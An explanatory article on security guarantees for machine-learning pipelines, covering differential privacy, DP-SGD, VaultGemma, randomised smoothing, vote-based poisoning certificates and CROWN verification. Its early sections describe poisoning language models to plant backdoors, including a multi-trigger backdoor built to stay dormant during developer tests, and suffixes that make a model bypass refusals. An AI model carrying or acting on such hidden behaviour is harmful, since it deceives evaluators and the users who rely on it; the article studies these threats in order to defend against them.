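# Security guarantees for machine-learning pipelines: composability, quantifiability, verifiability and auditability

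## What a security guarantee for a machine-learning pipeline says

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. The pipeline is all the work behind a model, which includes collecting and processing data, then training the model, evaluating it, converting it for release and serving it to users. A security guarantee for a pipeline is a claim that a stated harm stays within a stated limit against a stated adversary. The adversary may be a stranger on the web, a supplier, an employee or a paying customer. The harm may be a leaked medical record, behaviour deliberately hidden in the model, or a wrong answer that someone provoked.

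Developers often offer looser assurances. In his talk *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, given in March and again in April 2026, the Aalto University computer scientist Sebastian Szyller caricatured the usual assurance as "We aligned it. It won't leak." He argued that machine learning needs guarantees that are composable, quantifiable, verifiable and auditable.

### What an adversary can change at each stage

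In ordinary software, an attacker has to alter code, and security tools can flag the altered lines. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that a model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker can change that behaviour by tampering with the data and leave no obvious trace in the finished system. Adding or altering training records to change the model is called poisoning. Poisoning is often used to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger.

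Data collection is the most exposed stage because developers gather much of their text from the public web, where anyone can write. In 2025 the security researcher Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They suggest that a small number might poison a model of any size. This is an extrapolation, but a worrying one, because if the number needed hardly grows with model size, a larger dataset offers little protection.

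During data processing, people and programs filter, label and deduplicate the records. An adversary who learns the filter's rules can write text that passes the filter, and an insider can change the rules or the labels. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone with access to the training machines can add records, deviate from the agreed procedure, or edit the weights directly.

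An adversary can undermine evaluations meant to catch these threats by tampering with the test questions or scores, or by planning around the tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when several triggers are present at once. One trigger is a string that never occurs in the developer's own tests, so the model behaves well until a customer deploys it.

Then engineers convert the model for release. They often quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits, and copy the files to other machines. The file that users rely on therefore differs from the file that testers examined, and an adversary may replace it during the transfer. Szyller lists both quantisation and the integrity of transfers among his questions about where a model came from.

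Once the model is in service, the adversary chooses its inputs. Adding a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a forbidden request can make the model answer instead of refusing. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes a slower attack in which a customer sends many queries, trains a substitute model on the replies, and uses the substitute to find harmful inputs, which often work on the original too. Hardware side channels, such as a chip's timing or power draw, can also expose the data that the model is processing.

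### The six parts of a guarantee

Because attackers can enter a pipeline at many points, a security guarantee has to specify six things: the protected property, the adversary, the assumptions, the limit, the chance of failure and the stages covered. Security engineers usually sort protected properties into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (the system keeps running). The threat model describes what the adversary knows, can change and wants.

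"We removed personal data" is a good example of such a claim. Szyller recalls OpenAI's statement that it removes personally identifying information from training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it output names, email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI's statement may well have been sincere, since a filter can run on every record and still miss some personal data. The table compares the bare claim with a complete one, using invented figures.

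| Part | "We removed personal data" | A complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Protected property | Personal data, undefined | Confidentiality of the email addresses and phone numbers in the collected text |
| Adversary | None | Any customer, with any number of prompts, who has no other access to the collected text |
| Assumptions | None | Training used only the filtered records; the checkers draw their sample at random and recognise every address and number |
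| Limit | Zero, by implication | Prompts can draw addresses or numbers from at most 1,000 of 10 million records |
| Chance of failure | Zero, by implication | 5% |
| Stages covered | Data processing, by implication | Data collection to training; text that customers type in later is outside |

The figures in the last column could come from a simple check in which reviewers read 30,000 filtered records, drawn at random, and find no address or number. If one record in 10,000 still contained an address or number, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. A filtered set that exceeded the limit would therefore pass the check at most 5% of the time.

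The complete version covers much less than the bare one seemed to. It does not cover names, home addresses or illnesses, and a model might still guess a correct email address from a person's name and employer. Removing identifiers does not guarantee anonymity either. Szyller mentions linkage attacks, which identify people by matching supposedly anonymous records against another dataset.

### From "we tested it" to "provably holds"

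Szyller arranges guarantees on a scale from empirical to formal. An empirical guarantee means that people attacked the system and did not break it. A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability, like the sampled one above. A formal guarantee is proven to hold under stated assumptions. He puts robustness (a model's resistance to manipulated inputs) and weak forms of privacy towards the empirical end, differential privacy further along, and cryptography at the formal end. He jokingly puts "never doing anything" at the formal end too, and a system without outputs does indeed leak nothing.

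Szyller objects to relying on empirical testing because a failed attack does not bound what a better attack could achieve. In the March version of the talk, he allows that attacks are useful for catching bugs and flawed assumptions, but says that relying on them assumes the tester is the best attacker there is, and future attackers will be better. Papernot made the same distinction in 2018. A developer can measure how strongly a model has memorised particular training records, but this does not guarantee that it has memorised none.

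The scale combines two questions, how we know a claim is true and whether the claim is about probabilities. Differential privacy is in the middle, among the statistical guarantees, because it limits probabilities, but that limit is proved as a theorem. A method's place on the scale can also depend on how it is used. In March Szyller described randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, as empirical, but in April he used the word "certified" for it.

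Of his four properties, "verifiable" needs the most care. Szyller uses it for the existence of a formal definition, and "auditable" for the possibility of checking correctness. Much of the literature calls any checkable proof verifiable, and so does he when he lists "verifiable computation", the art of proving that a computation ran correctly. The two words stay apart if "verifiable" attaches to the claim and its proof, and "auditable" to the system that somebody built. His short wordings then expand as follows:

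- Composable ("stack guarantees across the whole pipeline"): guarantees for parts of the pipeline yield a known guarantee for the whole.
- Quantifiable (adjust the settings to "reach desired level"): the strength of the protection is a number that bounds the adversary's success, and someone can set or compute it.
- Verifiable ("formal definition of the guarantee"): the guarantee is exact enough to prove, and others can check the proof.
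- Auditable ("possible to check correctness"): someone other than the maker can check, from evidence, that the system as built and run meets the guarantee.

A privacy guarantee can be verifiable without being auditable. For example, a hospital might train a model with a method whose privacy proof any mathematician can check, but give outsiders no way to tell whether it used that method.

### Differential privacy

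Papernot observed that nobody knew how to formally specify what a secure model should do. "Solve the intended task and nothing else" is clear enough in English but has no precise version. Privacy did have a formal definition, differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the distribution of a computation's outputs.

Let M be a randomised algorithm, such as a training procedure, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

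Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together and gives more protection. A common relaxation, written (ε, δ), adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for outcomes that exceed the ratio bound. The definition assumes nothing about what the adversary knows or tries, so, as Papernot notes, it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

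Randomised response, an old survey technique that Szyller uses as an example, shows how ε is calculated. An interviewer asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each respondent privately flips a fair coin. Respondents who get heads tell the truth. Those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. The ratio for the answer "no" is also 3 because the two probabilities are swapped, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

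That number means that an eavesdropper who hears one answer can multiply the odds on someone's true answer by at most three, so a suspicion of 50% can rise to 75%, and one of 10% to 25%. The survey can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes. If their share of the population is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 400 "yes" answers out of 1,000 point to a true share of about 30%. A coin that comes up heads less often would give a smaller ε and a noisier estimate.

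This guarantee has all six parts. The protected property is one person's true answer, and the adversary is anyone who hears the reply. The assumptions are that the coin is fair and that respondents follow the rules. The limit is a factor of three, the chance of failure (δ) is zero, and the stage covered is data collection.

### Tools from cryptography

Differential privacy limits what outputs reveal, but it gives an outsider no evidence about which data or code a developer used. Engineers use techniques from cryptography to provide that evidence.

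A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Anyone who holds the hash of a dataset can therefore check later whether a copy is identical to the original.

The holder of a secret key uses it to sign a file, and anyone can check the digital signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but it is not evidence that the contents are good.

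A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it. A developer might hash the training data together with a random string, publish the result before training, and disclose the data and the string to an auditor a year later. The developer cannot swap the data in the meantime, and the public learns nothing about it from the fingerprint.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes an example. Google ran a circuit-checking program on a secret quantum circuit and published a proof whose public part included limits on the circuit's size.

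A trusted execution environment (TEE) is protected hardware that runs code in isolation and can produce an attestation of which code it ran. An attestation is a signed statement about which code, data or process produced a result. It does not show that the input was sound, a limit Szyller describes as "garbage in, attested garbage out". Zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs both scale poorly, and outsiders still have to inspect the code.

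### Why cryptography is the model, and how its assumptions age

Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the keys secret. They also state their assumptions and ideally prove that breaking the scheme would require solving a problem that, as Szyller puts it, nobody has managed to solve. For example, the public key in the widely used RSA scheme contains the product of two huge secret primes, and Scientific American explains that the conventional thinking is that larger primes make the multiplication harder to undo. Papernot credits the field's progress to the formal "security game", which defines what the adversary can do and what counts as winning. Keeping the design secret would not help machine learning much, because attacks developed on a substitute model transfer well to the target. A cryptographic proof covers only correct implementations, and Szyller lists the testing programmes,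 audits and side-channel work that supplement it.

Explicit assumptions can still fail, as work on RSA signatures showed in 2026. In September, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, a team made forgery practical against 1,024-bit keys, a length already deprecated. In November, Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers repeated the attack with two AI agents. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery took 391 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), down from 1,380, and 3.2 days, down from five months. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation. A separate paper proposed a method that, after one shared preparation, would factor each further 1,024-bit key with about a thirtieth of the computing, though so far only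 in a mathematical model.

The attackers forged signatures without factoring the key directly, which would still take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years. They needed a signing service that would accept about four billion inputs of their choosing, so the attack does not work against a device that hashes each message itself. The signatures' safety depended on the adversary's access, the second of the six parts, as much as on the mathematics.

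*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 9 November that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. That became harder to say with confidence on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They named no schemes and saw no immediate threat to the public. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been at a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key schemes, is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

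The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urges a faster move to them. Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the structured lattice problems behind those standards, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, judged the attack far beyond practical reach at the sizes in use. The group still recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which engineers can replace any one scheme quickly.

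If a signature scheme is broken, a forger can attach the developer's name to a poisoned dataset, and TEE attestations signed with that scheme can no longer be trusted. Adversaries can also store encrypted training data now and decrypt it later if the encryption is broken. The privacy of the coin-flip survey does not depend on a computationally hard problem, so advances in factoring will not change its factor of three. A guarantee that does depend on such a problem should list the scheme and key length among its assumptions, so that readers can tell when it no longer holds.

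## Quantifiability: stating how strong the protection is

The coin-flip survey's factor of three limits how much any eavesdropper can learn, and the interviewer can change that limit by using a coin with different odds. Anyone can also calculate how much precision the survey loses. With 1,000 respondents and a true share of 30%, the coin raises the standard error of the estimate from 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points, so the survey needs about four and a half times as many people to be as precise as one without a coin.

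A guarantee is quantifiable if its number passes the same four tests:

- The number bounds the success of every adversary in the threat model, including adversaries nobody has met yet.
- It translates into the adversary's chance of success.
- A setting moves it predictably.
- The developer knows what it costs in accuracy or computing.

Many published security figures are measured scores, such as the share of test attacks that a filter stopped. These scores fail the first test. Hammoudeh (2023) wrote in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that most defences against poisoning and backdoors were empirical and that adaptive attackers can easily evade them.

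A developer can set a bound in advance, such as ε in differential privacy, and train the model to respect it. This bound is the same for every record. Alternatively, someone can compute a certificate after training, which is a limit within which an adversary provably cannot change a given prediction. Certificates vary from input to input, and some are zero.

### What ε means for an attacker

In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. If a cancer clinic trained the model on its patients, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags.

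The definition of differential privacy limits these rates directly. Let d be the dataset with a patient's record and d′ the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of all trained models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The TPR is the probability that training on d produces a model in S, and the FPR is the probability that training on d′ does. Putting both into the definition gives

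TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The limit holds however the attacker chose S.

At ε = 1, δ = 10^-5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker identifies at most 2.7% of members. Suppose 1,000 of a city's million residents are in the clinic's data, and the attacker tests everybody. On average the attack would flag about 10,000 outsiders and at most 27 patients, so a flagged person would almost certainly be an outsider.

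At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same calculation gives a limit of 2,981%, which is meaningless because the TPR can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "not a member" gives a second inequality, which keeps the TPR below 99.97%, but that is weak protection. A large ε still constrains an attacker who must keep false positives rare. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the TPR limit for ε = 8 is 3%. The table uses the tighter of the two inequalities, with δ = 10^-5 throughout.

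| ε | Most members an attacker can catch at 1% false positives | The same at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.008% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0% |
| 16 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

### Training under a privacy limit

The usual way to train a model under such a limit is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set it out as a loop:

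1. Draw a random batch, giving each record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every weight to reduce the model's error on that record.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a threshold C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
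5. Adjust the weights accordingly, and record the privacy cost of the step.

With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays the same. Without clipping, a single unusual record could shift the weights arbitrarily far, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect. Ordinary training often clips too, but usually after averaging the batch, which does not limit any one record's gradient. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that tightly calculating how far one record can shift the finished model is computationally intractable in general, so DP-SGD imposes a limit by clipping.

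Abadi and colleagues proved that, over a certain range, the noise required is proportional to the sampling probability and to the square root of the number of training steps, and inversely proportional to ε. Halving ε therefore requires about twice the noise, as does training for four times as many steps at the same ε.

The published ε also depends on the accountant, the procedure that adds up the privacy loss from all the steps. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the records. The best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, and their own accounting gave 1.26. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker could identify up to 99.99% of members under the first bound and up to 3.5% under the second. The noise and the model were the same in both cases, and only the proof had improved. Because a published ε is an upper bound that a better proof can lower, comparing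 two models' values makes little sense without checking how each developer did the accounting.

DP-SGD's guarantee assumes an adversary who knows the training method, has the finished weights and may control every training record except the one being protected. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* objects that this is far more access than a customer has, because a deployed language model usually exposes only its outputs. The objection is fair for a model that stays on its owner's servers, where a narrower threat model might allow less noise, but it does not apply to models that people can download or that run on phones. A company that relies on keeping its weights secret has to add that secrecy to its assumptions.

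### What privacy costs a language model

Clipping and noise make a model worse, and developers can now predict by how much. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to estimate the loss, a measure of prediction error, for a given ε, dataset and amount of computing. For the same amount of computing, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. More computing sometimes improved the model almost not at all unless ε or the dataset also grew.

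Google used this work to build VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters that it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Averaging over such a large batch reduces the noise on each weight's gradient to about a millionth of the clipping threshold. With batches of 1,000 sequences, the same noise would be about 500 times larger after averaging. The final loss came within 1% of the prediction, so VaultGemma does well on the third and fourth tests.

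Privacy protection still reduced the model's performance substantially. The team compared the model with Google's non-private Gemma 3 and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
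| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the lag at roughly five years. Part of the gap to Gemma 3 probably comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design and training recipe rather than from privacy. The large loss on trivia makes sense because limiting each sequence's influence suppresses facts that appear in only a few sequences.

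VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model trained privately from scratch. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) cited it as evidence that the method works at production scale, but the talk was mainly about fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

Privacy noise grows with model size, which is one obstacle to training larger models. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, explain that the useful part of a gradient, the signal, is concentrated in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them. As a layer gets wider, the noise grows with the square root of the width, but clipping keeps the signal at a fixed size. Developers normally choose the learning rate, the size of each training step, on a small model and reuse it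 on a large one. This stops working under privacy noise because the learning rate scales the signal and the noise equally, so changing it cannot restore their ratio. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the small model's noise and clipping until each layer has the same ratio as in the large model. In their experiments, the learning rate then carried over, which reduces the compute needed for tuning but does not remove the noise from the large model.

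Fine-tuning takes less compute and works with larger models, but making it private can still reduce accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, mostly products and models newer than GPT-J's original training data. They then prompted the models to write articles on those topics, and a program split each answer into single claims and checked them against the real article. The original model got 32.9% of its claims right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, which is no better than the original model.

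Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. For example, the gap between ordinary and private fine-tuning at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on the AI articles. But human reviewers saw the same pattern. Among the better answers, they found support in the source article for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The private models also often scored better than the ordinary one on the standard measure of text prediction while getting more facts wrong, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the loss of factual accuracy.

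These results look bad for private fine-tuning on rare facts. At ε = 8, the model showed no measurable gain on the AI articles, and the formal limit on an attacker's true-positive rate was still 99.97% at a 1% false-positive rate. Models learn facts that recur across many records more easily, though Ramesh and colleagues found that stricter privacy budgets kept models from learning even facts repeated many times.

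### Large limits and small units

Critics object that many published values of ε are too large to mean much. *ScoreShield* (2026), for example, describes a private way to release the similarity scores that a model uses to look up entries in a database. With one 12-billion-parameter model and a database of 22,880 entries, accuracy was 55.5% without privacy. It fell to 39.4% at ε = 1 and about 40% at ε = 10, both below the baseline of 46.4%. It returned to 55.0% only at ε = 100 and δ = 0.01.

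At ε = 100 the factor e^ε has 44 digits, so the inequality rules out no practical attack. A δ of 0.01 is also too large, because a system that published each entry with a probability of 1%, or about 229 of the 22,880, would satisfy it. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records, which here is about 0.00004.

Szyller answers the complaint that privacy destroys a model's usefulness by saying that "large quantifiable leakage is better than infinite leakage". He is right about values of ε such as 8, which still limit a cautious attacker, but the argument does not extend to an ε of 100. Clipping and noise may well reduce memorisation at that value, but the only evidence would be failed attacks, so the guarantee would be empirical even though it comes with an ε.

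A developer can also make ε look small by protecting a small unit. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the definition to single characters of a prompt. The factor e^ε can apply once for each unit in which two datasets differ, so in general the guarantee for a group of k units is kε, and δ grows as well. An eight-letter surname is therefore protected at 8ε.

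The same arithmetic applies to VaultGemma. Its unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a document that fills five sequences has an ε of up to 10. The training mixture included some documents as many as seven times, and the VaultGemma Team counted repeated sequences as separate units. For a short document with seven copies, the general rule gives ε = 14, although a more careful analysis might lower that. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in a single sequence but can generally supply one that appears in many. They say it would be better to protect whole users wherever the developer can tell which data belongs to whom. Developers can seldom tell this for text scraped from the web.

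*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains models for its Android keyboard with the device as the unit of protection, counting how many training rounds each phone can join. In the earlier system, phones computed their own updates whenever they were available, and each could contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. The new system first gathers encrypted data from all the phones, then uses each phone's data equally often and spaces those uses as far apart as possible. Google reports better accuracy at a smaller ε as a result, which is encouraging because the gain came from scheduling and did not require a weaker promise to users.

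Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning records. The VaultGemma Team warn that the model may already have memorised personal data during its original training, and that fine-tuning does not erase it. A useful privacy claim therefore includes ε, δ, the unit of privacy and the dataset covered.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate against small alterations meant to make a classifier mislabel an image, an attack that differential privacy does not stop. It works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the classifier on each one. The most common label is the final answer.

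Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No alteration shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the winner. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a point, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

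The formula for R follows from how much the noise around the original image overlaps with the noise around the moved one. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap when r is small. In the worst case, the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). R is the distance at which the two become equal. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, and in the worst case each label would have a probability of 50% at that distance.

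The defender cannot observe pA exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and use a lower bound that has a small, chosen probability of being wrong, such as 0.1%. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee. At 0.1%, up to about ten of every 10,000 certified images could have wrong certificates on average.

More samples allow a larger certificate. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can claim that pA is at least 0.933, which makes R about 0.75. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on pA rises to 0.9993 and R to about 1.6. The radius roughly doubles, but every prediction takes a hundred times as much computation. Raising σ also enlarges the radius for given probabilities, but heavier noise obscures the image and lowers pA, so the defender has to measure which σ works best.

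Szyller described the method as empirical in March and as certified in April, and each description fits a different way of using it. A developer who only averages some noisy answers has no bound. To get the certificate, the developer has to count the labels, bound pA and compute R.

Researchers summarise such certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. In April 2026 Szyller called the radii "still tiny for anything complex". The example above supports this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An alteration of length 0.64 spread evenly over all of them changes each value by 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Whether pixel distance is the right property to certify is a separate question.

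### Voting against poisoned data

Certificates can also cover the training data. In partition voting, the developer splits the training records into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. An attacker who adds or deletes one record changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose that 250 models vote on whether an email is an invoice, an advert, a personal letter or something else. "Invoice" gets 150 votes and "advert" gets 70, with the other 30 spread over the remaining labels. Each poisoned record can at worst move one vote from "invoice" to "advert", which cuts the lead by two. If the winner has n1 votes and the runner-up n2, the prediction is safe against

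floor((n1 − n2 − 1)/2)

added or deleted records, where "floor" means rounding down. Here that is 39. After 39 poisoned records "invoice" still wins by 111 to 109, and a 40th could produce a tie.

The certificate comes from counting votes, so it has no sampling error, but it rests on two assumptions. The rule that assigns a record to a part must depend only on that record, for instance on its hash. If the developer assigned records in order, one insertion could shift all the later records into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always gives the same model. Replacing a record counts as a deletion plus an addition, so it can change two votes.

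The developer chooses how many parts to split the training data into. More parts allow larger voting leads, but each model then learns from less data and votes less reliably. The developer finds out the actual certificates only after training, one prediction at a time.

Hammoudeh extended the idea to models that predict a quantity, such as a price. The ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions. Each model in effect votes on whether the answer lies above or below a threshold, so the same kind of counting applies. He also split the data by feature, giving each model different columns of a table, to certify predictions against an attacker who controls some of the columns. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the voting rule. In one of his examples with four models, a run-off between the top two labels certified a prediction against one corrupted column, while an ordinary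 vote certified it against none.

The certified numbers are still small compared with known attacks. Certifying a prediction against the 250 malicious documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiment would require the winning label to lead by 501 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. That is feasible for a spam filter, but for a large language model it would mean running 501 models to produce each answer, and free text has no short list of labels to vote on.

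## Verifiability of a finished model

The certificates in the last section depended on how a developer trained or ran a model, for instance on splitting the data among 501 copies. A customer who downloads a model usually gets only a file of weights. The weights determine the output for every input, so in principle anyone who has them can settle any question about the model's outputs. Questions about how it was trained are different, because training with and without a particular patient's record can produce identical weights. Nobody can therefore work out ε from the weights alone.

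A verifiable claim about a finished model specifies a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs meet for all of them, and it comes with a proof that others can check. For example, "For this photograph of a stop sign, changing every pixel by up to 2% never changes the label" is exact enough to prove. The claim "The model recognises stop signs" is too vague to prove because nobody has defined the set of all pictures of stop signs.

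### By design or after training

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) separates properties that developers build into a model from properties they check after training. The white paper came from engineers in the aviation, rail and car industries, where regulators expect evidence before a system carries passengers.

Monotonic networks are an example of proof by design. Suppose a bank wants a loan score that never falls when an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. The developer can force every weight between the income and the score to be zero or positive, and use only activation functions (the simple curves a network applies to its intermediate sums) that never decrease. A higher income then cannot lower any later value, including the score. An outsider can check that a model complies just by looking at the signs of its weights.

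Developers can also limit how much each layer stretches distances. If each of a model's three layers at most doubles the distance between two inputs, the whole model increases it at most eightfold, so changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.08.

The developer has to choose such constraints before training, and they restrict what the model can learn. The bank's model, for example, could never learn that an implausibly high stated income is a warning sign. Checking a model after training doesn't restrict what it can learn and also works on models made by others, but the prover has to handle whatever weights training produced. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues listed poor scaling to deep networks as a major problem with these checks.

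### Bound propagation

Most proofs about trained networks concern local robustness, which means that a given input keeps its label under every sufficiently small change. The permitted changes form a box around the input. Even a tiny box holds too many inputs to test one by one, so verification tools compute bounds on the network's outputs that hold for the whole box. Many of these tools build on a method called CROWN.

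A very small network is enough to show how it works:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

ReLU, the most common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and someone wants to prove that y stays above 0.7.

The simplest approach tracks the lowest and highest values at each step. The first sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither. Subtracting the second range from the first gives y a range of 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 to 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, which is too wide to prove the claim. But y can never be 0.6, because the first sum is 1.3 only when x1 is 0.9 and the second is 0.7 only when x1 is 1.1. The approach misses this because plain intervals don't record that both sums depend on x1.

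CROWN preserves it by writing the limits as formulas in the inputs:

1. Find the range of each sum that enters a ReLU.
2. Over that range, enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the whole range is positive, both lines coincide with the ReLU.
3. Start at the output and work backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper limit on the output, use the upper line where the ReLU is multiplied by a positive number and the lower line where it is multiplied by a negative one. For a lower limit, do the reverse.
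4. Once only the inputs are left, evaluate the formula at the worst corner of the box.

In a deeper network, step 1 needs a separate backward pass for each layer, so the method proceeds from the first layer to the last.

In the example, both ReLUs equal their lines, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. That lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which proves the claim.

The lines are less accurate when a ReLU's range includes zero. Let x1 range from 0.4 to 0.8 instead. The second sum, call it z, now lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, which gives (2/3)(z + 0.2), and CROWN's usual rule takes z itself as the lower line. The lower limit on y becomes

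(x1 + x2) − (2/3)(x1 − x2 + 0.2),

which is smallest, at about 0.67, when both inputs are 0.4.

| Range of x1 (x2 from 0.4 to 0.6) | Plain intervals | Linear bounds | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.67 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

On the wider box, y still stays above 0.7, but CROWN can no longer prove it. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a method sound if everything it establishes is true. CROWN is sound but incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some true claims. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that a bad input exists.

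An exact method would split the problem into two cases. Where x1 is at least x2, y equals 2·x2, and elsewhere y equals x1 + x2. Both expressions are at least 0.8, which is enough to decide whether the property holds. But every ReLU whose input range includes zero can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce about 10^15 cases.

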